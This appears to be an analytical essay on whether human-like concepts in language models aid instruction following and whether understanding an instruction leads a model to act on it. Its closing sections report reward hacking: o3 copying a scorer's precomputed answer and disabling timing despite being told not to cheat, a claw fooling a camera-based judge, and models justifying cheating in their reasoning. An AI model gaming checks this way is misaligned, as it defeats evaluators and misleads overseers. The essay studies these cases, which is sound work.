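Only the claim about fewer examples is premise 4. Models could both have human-like structure and follow instructions well simply because they are large and well trained. And if tuning makes the structure human-like, the structure develops too late to have made the tuning easier, though it might still help the tuned model follow new kinds of instructions.

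### A comparison of 77 models

Studdiford and colleagues provide most of the evidence that models with more human-like representations tend to follow instructions better. They used triplet judgments about everyday objects from 77 open models to compare how each model and people arrange the objects. The models' Procrustes scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.49, where 1 would be an exact match with people.

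Instruction tuning was the strongest predictor of a high score among the model features examined. Its regression coefficient was 0.13, meaning that a tuned model scored about 0.13 higher than an otherwise similar base model, a big difference when the best score is 0.49. Wider layers and a longer maximum input also predicted higher scores, but less strongly. Larger models scored higher too, but size added no predictive power once the regression accounted for the other features. The pattern held for 213 emotion words such as "dread" and "rage", where the coefficient for tuning was 0.235.

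The researchers also compared the scores with models' published results on standard tests.

| Test | What it covers | Correlation with the Procrustes score |
|---|---|---|
| BigBenchHard | Difficult reasoning tasks of many kinds | 0.74 |
| MMLU | Knowledge of academic and professional subjects | 0.71 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 0.68 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 0.56 |
| MUSR | Reasoning in several steps | 0.36 |

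Following instructions does not stand out here, since tests of general ability correlate with human-like structure at least as strongly. But IFEval and BigBenchHard correlate with each other at only 0.44, so general ability may not explain the whole link. Writing $S$ for the structure score, $I$ for IFEval and $B$ for BigBenchHard, the correlation between $S$ and $I$ with $B$ held constant is

$$r_{SI\cdot B}=\frac{r_{SI}-r_{SB}\,r_{IB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{SB}^2)(1-r_{IB}^2)}}=\frac{0.68-0.74\times 0.44}{\sqrt{(1-0.74^2)(1-0.44^2)}}\approx 0.59$$

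This is a rough figure, because not every model has a published result on every test. Still, most of the link survives.

A more important limitation is that the correlation is with scores on IFEval, which checks explicit requirements that a computer program can verify, such as writing more than 400 words or leaving out a certain word. These requirements test literal meaning, so a model could pass every item and still misjudge what a user intends, for example by deleting the invoices before the audit. The correlation also pools base and tuned models. Tuning raises IFEval results by design, and tuned models also score higher on the triplets, so the correlation could appear even if structure and instruction following were unrelated among tuned models alone.

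Two exceptions show that the connection is loose. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 has a reported BigBenchHard score of 90.9, yet some open models with far lower scores matched people's arrangement of the objects better, so a very capable model doesn't need the closest match. FastText also matched people's arrangement notably well, but it is just a list of fixed word vectors and can't follow instructions. A human-like arrangement of objects is therefore clearly not enough for following instructions.

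### A test that is itself an instruction

The result about tuning has a more serious problem, because the test required the skill that instruction tuning teaches. Every triplet question ended with "Respond only with the item name," so a model had to follow an instruction before its answers could be used to measure how it represented items such as lions and banjos.

Suppose a base model's representations would give the human answer 80% of the time, but on half the questions the model loses track of the task and in effect picks an item at random. Its answers would then agree with people's only 65% of the time (half of 80% plus half of 50%), and the arrangement computed from them would look much less human than the representations are. The sampling method may have made this worse, because Studdiford and colleagues used each model's default settings, which usually make word choice partly random,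 and a base model tends to spread its probability over many more continuations than a tuned one.

The scores for individual models suggest that something like this happened.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.369 | 0.433 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.143 | 0.460 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.294 | 0.446 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.104 | 0.459 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.363 | 0.492 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.175 | 0.103 |

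Between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, the tuned model's score rose slightly while the base model's fell by more than half. The two generations of Qwen's 7B model show the same pattern. The newer base models probably handled the question badly. It is hard to believe that they had lost most of their knowledge of how objects relate and that a comparatively short period of tuning then restored it all.

A few developers release versions of a model from successive stages of its later training, but these don't settle the question either. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2's score rose from 0.299 to 0.392 after training on instructions with good responses, then to 0.414 over two further stages. Most of the gain came when the model was learning to answer in the form requested, so it could reflect better structure or better test-taking. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 rose from 0.179 to 0.357, then fell to 0.241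 after a final round of reinforcement learning.

(The appendix that lists these stages also gives a score of 0.358 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. In the full ranking of models, that score belongs to Tulu 3, a tuned version. Leaving Llama out makes the average gain at the first stage larger, from 0.24 to 0.34 instead of from 0.27 to 0.33.)

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) compares testing a model's knowledge of language by computing the probability it gives to a word or sentence and by asking it a question about that word or sentence. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (2024) applies both methods to judging which events are plausible. With most of the prompts, most models did no better than chance, although the probabilities they gave to the sentences reflected considerable knowledge of plausibility.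 This was true of both base and tuned models. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) argues that the demands of a task hide more of a model's ability when the model is small.

Tuning sometimes made the sentence probabilities less sensitive to plausibility, whereas the triplet scores suggest the opposite. Measuring sentence probabilities doesn't require the model to follow instructions.

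*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tested whether a model's answers to questions about language match its own probabilities better than they match another model's. It found no better match after accounting for how similar the two models were. The paper concludes that the knowledge models show when prompted is real but distinct from the knowledge that sets their probabilities, not just a noisy reading of it. Tuning could therefore make a model's answers about similarity more human-like without much changing the representations it uses for other work.

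There is also good evidence that base models already have human-like structure. Xu and colleagues found it in the base version of Llama 3 70B, using a definition task that needs no instructions. The triplet comparison would be much fairer if it avoided requests too. A researcher could give base and tuned models the same unfinished sentence, "Of all these things, a banjo is most like a", and compare the probabilities of "guitar" and "lion". If the gap between base and tuned models closed, that would mean tuning had mostly improved the models' ability to follow the test's instructions. I expect the gap to shrink a good deal.

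### Comparisons with the brain

Brain recordings avoid the problem because researchers don't have to ask the model anything. Instead, they use a regression to predict people's brain activity from a model's activations for the same text, as Saha and colleagues did. The correlation between predicted and actual activity in held-out recordings is often called a brain score.

Aw, Montariol and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain*, compared 8 base models with 17 instruction-tuned ones, the largest with 33 billion parameters. Tuning raised brain scores by 6.2% on average, with gains of 3.8% to 8.0% on three sets of brain recordings. To test whether the instructions mattered, they trained one model, LLaMA 7B, on the same data with the instructions removed. Its brain score still rose, but by less, so part of the gain came from the extra text. Some of the larger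 models gained little or nothing. Tuning generally did not improve the match between how hard words were for models to predict and how slowly people read them.

*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) later cast doubt on what brain scores measure. The study reanalysed brain recordings of people reading short passages, one of the three datasets that Aw and colleagues used. Earlier work on these recordings had split the sentences at random, so sentences from the same passage appeared in both the data used to fit the regression and the data used to test it. Scans taken close together in time resemble each other whatever the person is reading, so a regression can do well just by identifying which passage a sentence comes from.

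Feghhi and colleagues built a set of features that contained no language, only which sentences were neighbours in the same passage. These features predicted brain activity better than GPT-2 XL. They also accounted for about 82% of what GPT-2 XL explained in one experiment and 63% in the other. When the researchers avoided splitting any passage between the training and test data, three simple features accounted for most of GPT-2 XL's remaining success: sentence length, position in the passage, and fixed word vectors.

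This is a strong reason not to treat a high brain score as proof of human-like understanding. It is less of a concern when comparing a base model with its tuned version, since both process the same passages in the same order. But a 6% gain is small enough that it could come from the tuned model simply encoding sentence position more clearly.

In *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing*, Gao, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that instruction tuning did not help models predict people's brain activity and eye movements during reading. They used data from about 50 people reading five science articles, and based the predictions on the models' attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each word draws on the others. The predictions improved steadily as models grew from 774 million to 65 billion parameters, but base and tuned models of the same size did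 equally well. A second set of recordings, of people listening to a Chinese audiobook, gave the same result.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Gao and colleagues relied mainly on LLaMA and its tuned versions, and LLaMA models were among those for which Aw and colleagues reported little or no improvement. If tuning does bring a model closer to the brain, the effect is small and appears mainly in small models.

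Gao and colleagues also put "Please translate this sentence into German:" in front of ordinary sentences and measured how much the attention among each sentence's own words changed. It changed noticeably in the tuned models but not in the base LLaMA models. Putting five random words in front of the sentence produced no such difference between base and tuned models. So tuning seems to change how a model processes a sentence that comes with an instruction, and to leave ordinary reading much as it was. This would make sense if tuning mostly teaches a model to use representations it already has. The researchers did not alter the attention weights to see whether the translations got worse, so the link between these attention changes and behaviour is still a guess.

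### How little training a base model needs

If base models already have most of what they need to follow instructions, it should take very little to make them do so. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* that it takes even less than developers had assumed.

Hewitt and colleagues trained two base models on 1,030 good responses without the instructions that went with them. They also trained models on a single narrow task, such as writing poems from titles. Another language model then compared each model's responses to a wide range of instructions with those of a normally tuned model, and picked the better response to each instruction. A model as good as the normally tuned one would win 50% of the time.

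| Training | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School maths problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Models trained only on poems still answered some questions in prose. When asked how the US states got their names, the poetry model gave a plain explanation. Only the chess model replied in the format of its training data, with a list of moves.

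The researchers then did without training altogether. They wrote three rules by hand and used them to adjust Llama 2's probability for each next word $w$ after the text $x$:

$$p(w\mid x)\;\propto\;p_{\text{base}}(w\mid x)\;p_{\text{rules}}(w\mid x)$$

The rules made the model more likely to stop as its answer grew longer and less likely to repeat words, and they raised or lowered the probabilities of 15 words and symbols. For example, they made "I" and "should" less likely, because the base model tended to start refusals with such words. With the rules, Llama 2 won 24.4% of the comparisons, up from 2.4%. Dropping any one rule cut the figure to between 10% and 16%. None of the rules deals with what an instruction means, so when the adjusted model was asked about kickball and explained it, the connection between request and answer must have come from the base model.

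A direct test agrees. Hewitt and colleagues checked how often a model gives a higher probability to the right response for an instruction than to a good response to some other instruction:

$$p(\text{response}\mid\text{instruction})>p(\text{other response}\mid\text{instruction})$$

The base version of Llama 2 passed 80.4% of the time and the tuned version 77.4%. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. Tuning did not improve this ability, but it made good responses likely enough for the model to produce them.

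One possible explanation is that the base models' original training data already contained instructions paired with responses. This remains possible for Llama 2, but OLMo produced similar results even though its developers had not deliberately included such pairs.

These results are the best evidence that tuning builds on what models already learned from prediction. They don't establish premise 4, because nobody varied how human-like the base models were. The ranking test is also easy. When the request is for a tiramisu recipe, a response about tiramisu beats one about state names just by being on topic, and the word vectors of 2013 could probably rank those two correctly. Commonsense interpretation requires choosing between responses on the *same* topic. For example, after "clear out the old files before the audit", a plan that removes duplicates should be more probable than one that deletes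 everything over three years old. Running the ranking test on pairs like that, with base and tuned models, would take little work, and we would learn much more from it.

### When ordinary meanings help and when they get in the way

A model that has learned what words usually mean can follow most instructions more easily. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) tested how easily examples in a prompt could override those usual meanings. The researchers gave models examples of a task, such as film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", and asked for the label of a new review. In one version they swapped the labels, so that every positive review in the examples was marked "negative". They scored the answers against the original labels, so a model that followed the examples perfectly would swap its answers too and score 0%, while one that ignored them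 would score as usual.

Small models were mostly unaffected by the swap of "positive" and "negative". Google's base model PaLM followed the swap to some extent, which lowered its accuracy, measured against the original labels, to as low as 31%. The accuracy of Flan-PaLM, the tuned version, never fell clearly below the 50% expected from guessing. Tuning had made it harder to override the words' ordinary meanings.

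Instruction tuning did help when the researchers replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which have no relevant meaning. The smallest Flan-PaLM did 9.6% better than the base model of the same size and almost matched a base model nearly eight times larger. Wei and colleagues conclude that tuning strengthens both the use of ordinary meanings and the ability to learn new ones from examples, but the use of ordinary meanings more. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) confirmed that instruction-tuned models could not follow swapped labels. It proposes a form of training intended to make models learn more from the examples in the prompt while keeping the benefits of prior knowledge.

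In an online comment, Cirstea, who writes about AI alignment, suggested that the result could be some evidence that "Do What I Mean", the goal Teitelman's DWIM is named after, is "not-too-hard". The reasoning is presumably that people nearly always use words in their ordinary senses, so a model that relies on those senses will usually interpret an instruction as its author meant it.

The inference has some merit, but the experiment with swapped labels is odd evidence for it. Someone who supplies 16 examples of each label, all swapped, has made it very clear what they want the labels to mean. A model that still calls glowing reviews "positive" is following common usage and ignoring what this person means. Offices often have local meanings like this. If a firm uses "dead files" for closed cases that it must keep for ten years, a new assistant who is told this and then shreds them has not shown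 common sense.

Tuning doesn't necessarily have this effect, either. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, from a family of tuned models, followed the swap better than PaLM did, as its drop in accuracy from 90.3% to 22.5% shows. Wei and colleagues left that family out of their comparison of base and tuned models because they didn't know how else its training differed. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures are out of date. But the tension between usual and local meanings remains, since a stronger sense of what people usually mean can make a model quicker to understand most users and less likely to follow those who mean something else.

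### Learning from a few corrections

Premise 4 is most plausible where a person corrects a model and expects the correction to carry over to similar cases. Suppose an assistant estimates how much its manager would approve of a new action by averaging the verdicts it has had on earlier actions, giving more weight to similar ones. With $v_i$ for the verdict on earlier action $i$ and $s(x,x_i)$ for its similarity to the new action $x$, the estimate is

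$$\hat v(x)=\frac{\sum_i s(x,x_i)\,v_i}{\sum_i s(x,x_i)}$$

The manager has approved of deleting an old draft (+1) and objected to deleting an invoice (−1). The assistant is considering whether to delete a contract. If it groups documents as people do, a contract is much more similar to an invoice (perhaps 0.8) than to a draft (0.2). Weighting each of the manager's responses by similarity gives an estimate of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the assistant keeps the contract. An assistant that groups documents by file format might reverse the two similarities, because the draft and the contract are both text documents and the invoice is a spreadsheet. Its estimate would then be +0.6, and it would delete the contract.

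Both assistants received the same correction and could use the same rule to learn from it. The one with the odd categories would eventually learn what the manager meant, but only after the manager had objected to the loss of a contract, then a receipt, then a tax return. An assistant with human-like representations needs fewer corrections, so it destroys less while it is learning.

*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023) reports that, in its experiments, models with more human-like representations learned human values more efficiently and more safely, and generalised better. Safety here means how a system behaves while it is exploring, before it has fully learned what people want. This is the closest published result to premise 4, but it concerns learning values from feedback. A system also has to interpret an instruction such as "clear out the old files"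 before it has any feedback to learn from.

More human-like representations do not always help a model learn. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) predicted and found a U-shaped relationship between how closely a model's representations match people's and how well it learns from a few examples. Models with very similar or very dissimilar representations learned better than those in between, even after the researchers corrected for how well the models had done in their original training. The paper suggests this is one reason why earlier studies had not consistently found a benefit from human-like representations.

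The U-shape complicates premise 4. If something similar holds for language models and instructions, making a slightly human-like model moderately human-like could make it a worse learner. In a comparison of two models, either the more or the less human-like one could learn better, depending on where they sat on the curve.

*Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) considers whether human-like representations could help with alignment more broadly. It cites work in which researchers found dimensions inside a model related to honesty and other valued behaviour, then adjusted them to make the behaviour more common. The paper takes this as a hint that a human-like structure could help, at least by preparing a model for more precise interventions. The evidence is weak because researchers must be able to find a dimension to adjust it, but the dimension need not relate to the model's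 other concepts as people's concepts relate to each other.

### What would establish cause

Studdiford and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, and suggest training models that differ in chosen ways. Nobody appears to have done this for instruction following. In the closest experiment, Merlin and Toneva (2026) deliberately made language models worse at predicting brain activity (*When Language Models Lose Their Mind*).

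The researchers started with small versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama, and with brain scans of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* or stories from a radio programme. They added a component to each model that learned to predict the scans from the model's representations. They then trained the representations to make this prediction as hard as possible, while a separate part of the training kept the model good at predicting text. A control version went through the same procedure with the scans in scrambled order. Scrambled scans have nothing to do with the text, so the control had all the side effects of the training but lost no specifically brain-related information.

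Merlin and Toneva kept only pairs in which the two versions predicted text equally well but clearly differed in how well they predicted brain activity. They tested both versions on more than 200 language tasks covering grammar, meaning, reasoning and other skills. Overall, the control scored higher significantly more often. This difference was clear for BERT and Llama, just short of significance for GPT-2 with the *Harry Potter* scans, and inconsistent for GPT-2 with the radio stories.

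The scrambled control is a clever design, but the result supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's claim that a match with the brain is necessary for language skill. Brain activity during reading reflects the words and grammar of the text, so training a model to discard whatever predicts that activity will probably discard information about words and grammar too. The model will then do worse on tests of them, whether or not it needs to be brain-like. The tests also used probes, so they don't show what the models did with the information.

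The researchers also trained models to predict the scans *better*, and these beat the control in every setting. That comparison is less fair, because only the control had gone through training that worked against it. The improved models beat the original ones in most settings.

A version of this design could test premise 4. It would start from a single base model and produce three variants:

- one trained further to match people's judgments of which objects and situations are alike;
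- one trained on the same judgments with the names of the items shuffled, so that it learns an equally detailed arrangement that no person would recognise;
- one trained for just as long on ordinary text about the same objects and situations.

The similarity judgments would have to include situations, because knowing that a banjo is like a guitar wouldn't help a model follow instructions about an audit. The researchers would check that the variants predict text about equally well, then tune each on the same instructions, using 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 examples. They would repeat this with different samples, since results from only 30 examples could depend on which ones were chosen. People would then judge each variant's responses to new instructions whose literal and intended meanings differ.

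If $n(a)$ is the number of examples a variant needs to reach accuracy $a$, premise 4 predicts

$$n_{\text{human-like}}(a)<n_{\text{text}}(a)$$

The comparison with the variant trained on ordinary text matters most. Shuffled judgments contradict much of what the base model has learned, so the shuffled variant might do badly just because the training damaged it. If the human-like variant beat the shuffled one but only tied with the text-trained one, the experiment would show only that scrambling a model's concepts does harm, which few people doubt. It would also be worth training several human-like variants, from a slight match with people to a close one, because of the possible U-shape.

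Even a clear improvement would not show whether the tuned model was using the human-like structure or had benefited from it only during training. To test this, the researchers could shift the model's representation of "invoice" towards "duplicate" while it plans how to clear the shared drive. If the model then lists the invoices for deletion but not the contracts, its plan depends on how it represents invoices in relation to other concepts.

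## Understanding an instruction and acting on it

An assistant could represent invoices just as people do, predict correctly that its manager wants them kept, and delete them anyway. Premise 5 assumes that a model that interprets an instruction correctly will act on it. In ordinary use, models usually do. The clearest exceptions are in tasks where a model can raise its score by cheating. Models have cheated on such tasks even though they could state that the user wouldn't want it.

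### A genie that understands the wish

The Outcome Pump in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* has a safety feature called the Regret Button. The device makes any future in which its owner presses the button extremely unlikely. After the explosion throws the mother into the air, the owner reaches for the button, but a burning beam crushes the owner first. The device has met both conditions, since the mother is far from the building and nobody pressed the button. Yudkowsky concludes that a genie is safe only if it shares all the judgments behind the wish, in which case nobody would need to wish for anything.

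The Outcome Pump has no mind, so it can't know what its owner meant. An intelligent machine could, and some people have thought this solves the problem. They argue that if a machine can't understand "be friendly", it is too stupid to be dangerous, and if it can, its designers only have to tell it to be friendly.

The standard answer, from 2013, is usually shortened to "the genie knows, but doesn't care". A dangerously intelligent machine would understand the wish, perhaps better than the person who made it. But its designers would have had to give it goals earlier, when it understood very little, and it would use its later understanding to pursue those goals. Adding "once you understand what we meant, do that instead" doesn't help, because the early machine would need some way of recognising what they meant. If that method was slightly wrong, the finished machine would pursue something slightly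 wrong.

The usual mathematics of choice makes the same distinction. An agent picks the action $a$ with the highest expected value:

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\sum_s P(s\mid a)\,U(s)$$

Here $P(s\mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $s$ after action $a$, and $U(s)$ is how much the agent values that outcome. Everything the agent knows, including what people want, belongs in $P$. Suppose an assistant is 95% sure that deleting the invoices would upset the manager. If it values a tidier drive at 1 and an upset manager at −10, deleting them is worth 1 − 0.95 × 10 = −8.5, so it keeps them. If it values an upset manager at 0, deleting them is worth 1, so it deletes them. Both versions have the same $P$, so no test of their knowledge could tell them apart. The formula is an idealisation, because a language model has no separate table of values that researchers could inspect, but it shows why premises 1 to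 4 can't establish premise 5.

### Models that also do what people mean

Language models changed this debate because they could answer questions about the burning building sensibly. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that this should change some people's minds about how hard it is to specify human values. If the hard part was supposed to be stating what people value in a form that a machine could use, GPT-4 seems to have made substantial progress on this, since a program can query it about whether an outcome is acceptable. Barnett did not claim that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had predicted that AI would fail to understand human values.

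In a 2024 comment, Yudkowsky wrote, as in the note added to the story that year, that the story concerns what a machine would have to value. A superintelligence could obviously predict what people want done with the grandmother, and he would have said so in 2007. His point is about how much information has to get into the machine's preferences, the $U$ of the formula. He guesses a few tens of thousands of bits, each the answer to a yes-or-no question, and uses 13,333 as an example. The story claims that someone has to put this information there, and that a machine's ability to predict the answers doesn't mean anyone has. It doesn't claim that doing so is difficult.

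A commenter called cubefox answered Yudkowsky that instruction-tuned models not only know what users want but to a large extent do it, at least when the task requires only text. Exceptions included models' tendency to write rhymes when asked for a poem that doesn't rhyme. Another commenter agreed and asked when the problems were supposed to start. This commenter also asked whether it would count against the theory if a model matched the top 1% of people at long computer tasks, generally followed instructions as intended, showed no blatant disobedience and let people switch it off.

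A third commenter made a point about timing that weakens the 2013 argument, which assumed that designers must set a machine's goals before it understands anything. Language models first learn what people mean from text, and developers then train them to be helpful while they are still too weak to be very dangerous. The training can therefore aim at an understanding the models already have. The commenter added that several mechanisms could produce the same good behaviour, including real concern for the user, indifference and deception.

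The critics are right that such behaviour is evidence about premise 5. An assistant that removes the duplicates and leaves the invoices alone has acted on what the manager meant. But this is weak evidence of what it would do when the manager's wishes conflict with something else that training has rewarded.

### From having a concept to pursuing it

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), John Wentworth numerically estimated how likely an AI that understands human values is to be motivated by them. The essay starts with an imaginary simulation of every molecule in a group of people. The simulation would predict everything the people did, so it would contain their values in some sense, but nobody could find those values in it and tell a machine to pursue them.

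Neural networks are easier to work with, because they often represent a concept such as "tree" in a simple way, for example with a single direction among their activations. Wentworth thinks this is because "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of the information about a thing that matters from far away. The position of each molecule in a tree makes no difference to someone across the road. A network can't keep track of every molecule, so it learns the summary. Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that networks trained to predict would learn a similarly simple representation of human values.

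Wentworth was much less hopeful about getting a system to pursue those values. Developers would train it on feedback, which is only a rough guide to what people want. The system could do well by using the representation of human values it already has. It could also do well by learning exactly how the feedback works, including its mistakes. The feedback would have to be good enough to make human values a useful guide, but too noisy for the system to learn its quirks, and Wentworth wasn't sure that any feedback could be both. Even if the simple representation existed, Wentworth gave this step a 10% to 20% chance of working. Together the estimates give

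$$0.7\times0.1=0.07\qquad\text{to}\qquad0.7\times0.2=0.14$$

or roughly 10%, and Wentworth suggested perhaps half that in the long term.

These are one person's guesses from before chatbots were in wide use, and I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figures. 

The steep drop in the chance at the step that corresponds to premise 5 is more informative. The failure Wentworth most expected was that training would shape a system to look as though it was doing what people want.

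Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) considers what would follow if networks did not learn human concepts. They could not then follow instructions faithfully, because nothing inside them would correspond to what the user's words mean. Even a network that tried to obey could do something its user would hate. Wentworth thought there was a 10% to 20% chance that Yudkowsky was basically right about this. The evidence from words and objects counts against the most extreme version of this view, at least for current models.

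Yudkowsky replied with the more specific prediction that an AI would probably have concepts much like ours for things such as electrons, but would be less likely to share concepts that depend on how the thinker's mind works. For example, "easy to understand" depends on what takes people effort, and an AI might have no such concept. He put human values in this second group, along with corrigibility, which roughly means willingness to accept correction.

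In the studies of word ratings, GPT-4 rated the pleasantness of words much as people do. This result doesn't fit this prediction well, because how pleasant something is depends on how people react to it. But GPT-4 was predicting other people's reactions. Yudkowsky's worry is about the concepts an AI uses when it plans and thinks about itself, which rating tasks don't test.

Yudkowsky also doubted that machine learning could reliably point an AI at any chosen goal, even with the right concepts in place, and guessed that more of his disagreement with Wentworth was about this. Wentworth answered that they probably agreed, since current training methods seemed unlikely to do it. The two disagreed about premises 1 and 2, but neither thought ordinary training would make premise 5 hold reliably.

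### What people want and what they would approve of

A very accurate model of human judgment could even make things worse. In *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions*, Leo Gao (not the Gao who led the study of reading) considers what a language model learns about trees. People have some procedure for deciding whether a thing is a tree, and a model that predicts what people write will learn that procedure, including its mistakes. Someone who sees a good papier-mâché tree will call it a tree, so a model that predicts people well will predict this mistake. Training on text does much less to teach it what really is a tree in cases that would fool everyone.

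This matters when a system tries to satisfy the concept it has learned. In one early experiment, a simulated claw was supposed to grab a ball, and a person judged from a camera image whether it had. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked the same as grabbing it. Gao argues that telling a system in plain English to do the actual task doesn't solve this problem, because the system still has to connect those words to the right thing. The 2019 proposal to steer a system towards a phrase such as "human values satisfied" has the same weakness.

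An office assistant could fail in this way too. If it has learned that the manager checks only the top-level folders, it could tidy those and leave the rest disorganized, or delete whatever it couldn't sort. A more accurate representation of the manager's judgments would also help it predict what the manager won't notice.

Gao saw some hope that a capable system may learn the real category of trees anyway, if that category is useful for predicting the world in general. A commenter suggested that learning people's fallible judgments might be good enough for systems that don't push those judgments to extremes. Gao found this plausible, and said the argument was mainly about systems far more capable than people.

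### Whether skills and goals come together

Some people think the gap between knowing and wanting is smaller than the genie argument suggests, because a system acquires its abilities and its goals in the same training. Ben Garfinkel calls the opposite assumption, that these are separate processes, the process orthogonality thesis. A house-cleaning robot is a good case against it. Engineers can't write a formula for a clean house, and a robot that only minimised dust might throw out the carpets. Such a robot would be bad at housework, so nobody would buy it. Good cleaning robots will exist only once engineers find a way to teach them the unstated conditions.

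A common objection is that an AI system's goals come from whatever it was rewarded for in training, not from the instructions a user types. GPT-3, for example, was trained to produce plausible text, so it was helpful only to the extent that a helpful reply was also a plausible continuation.

The argument from cleaning robots works best when failures are obvious. An assistant that deletes invoices is bad at office work, and developers who see this will train it not to. The argument works less well when developers can measure a result but not how the system achieved it. Training a model to pass software tests makes it a better programmer, but it can also teach the model to pass tests by tampering with them. If models learn skills and goals together, they can learn bad goals along with useful skills.

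### How much strangeness is safe

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith argues that knowing early on what people mean by "honesty" doesn't make a model care about honesty, but makes the concept more likely to shape its motivations. Natural selection, by contrast, could not have made people directly want to maximise their genetic fitness, because until recently nobody had that concept.

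Carlsmith still thinks that AI motivations may turn out to be strange, but doubts that this has to be disastrous. A machine that pursued long-term goals with enormous power would need nearly perfect values, because it would magnify any small error. A machine that follows instructions safely has the more modest task of turning down dangerous options when they come up, and its reasons for doing so need not be fully human. Similarly, image classifiers make mistakes that no person would, but many are reliable enough for everyday use.

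This tolerance has limits. People find it harder to predict how a model with strange motivations will behave in a new situation. A model may also find a harmful plan that does not technically violate its own scruples. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with alien motives, even if it might work.

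Carlsmith was criticising Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, in *If AIs are trained on human data*, they respond to the question of whether such training makes AIs more likely to care about human concepts with "Yes, but this doesn't help much." They compare this to monkeys at typewriters, which are far more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet*, with typing errors corrected, than all of Shakespeare, but still have no realistic chance of doing so. Similarly, a model's drives might be loosely related to kindness without being what people mean by kindness. As an example of how strange the results of training can be, they cite chatbots that seem to put effort into keeping psychotic people psychotic.

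The comparison with monkeys depends on the target being extremely small. That may be true if the aim is a superintelligence that people could trust to run the world without correction. Carlsmith is aiming for an assistant that does as people ask and refuses to do serious harm, which is a much easier target. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that this would be a better first goal, but expect it to fail as well. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about whether a model's good behaviour will carry over to situations very unlike its training, and experiments on current models can test only a small part of that.

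### Cheating while knowing better

The most direct evidence against premise 5 comes from reward hacking, raising a score in a way that defeats its purpose. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a calculation. Its program searched the computer's memory for the answer that the scoring software had already worked out, returned that answer, and disabled part of the timing so that it appeared to take almost no time. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" each time.

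METR contrasts this with older cases, such as a game-playing program that had no concept of a race and drove a boat in circles to collect points when it was supposed to finish one. A lack of understanding can't explain o3's answers in the same way. However, a model that can recognise cheating when asked may not have done so while it was working, much as the chatbots offered a recipe for refrozen fish even though they could explain the danger.

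METR therefore tried stating the intention in the task. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the share of runs in which o3's first response included a plan to cheat.

| What METR added to the task | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| An instruction to stick to approaches the designer would have had in mind | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| The same request, with "reward hack" in place of "cheat" | 70% |
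| A note that the script would help Alzheimer's researchers, with a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

Each figure comes from only 20 runs, so the differences between rows may well be due to chance. But the model clearly kept cheating in most runs after being told not to. Perhaps it treated the task as a puzzle in which any solution was fair, and it may not have believed that the Alzheimer's researchers were real. On some other tasks, o3 consistently said that its cheating *was* what the user wanted. Those cases look more like failures of interpretation, so they count against premise 4 instead.

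Cheating was also rare in some settings. An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, and more than 43 times as often on another. The tasks in the second set were harder, and the model could see the whole scoring program, which may have suggested cheating and made it easier. People who attempted METR's tasks had a financial reason to score well, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in the way the models did. People occasionally cheated in simpler ways, such as starting the clock late.

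METR attributes this behavior to training. Developers train models with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score, and cheating can earn one. METR's tasks probably resembled that training more than the training in which models learn to do what users ask. A model could then have learned one habit for conversations and another for tasks with a score.

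### Measurements from 2026

A comparison between two DeepSeek models fits this explanation. Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested 13 models on tasks that required tools and found cheating rates from 0% to 13.9%. DeepSeek-V3 cheated in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. Both come from the same base model, so they probably began with nearly the same concepts, but R1-Zero had much more reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such tests, considers the comparison suggestive. R1-Zero also skipped the usual instruction tuning, which could also have contributed to the difference.

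In about 72% of the benchmark's cheating episodes, the model explicitly justified its cheating in its written reasoning, often presenting the trick as a legitimate solution. Some of these models may have misjudged what was allowed, while others may have been making excuses. Clearer instructions should help a model that has misunderstood, but not one that is ignoring what it knows.

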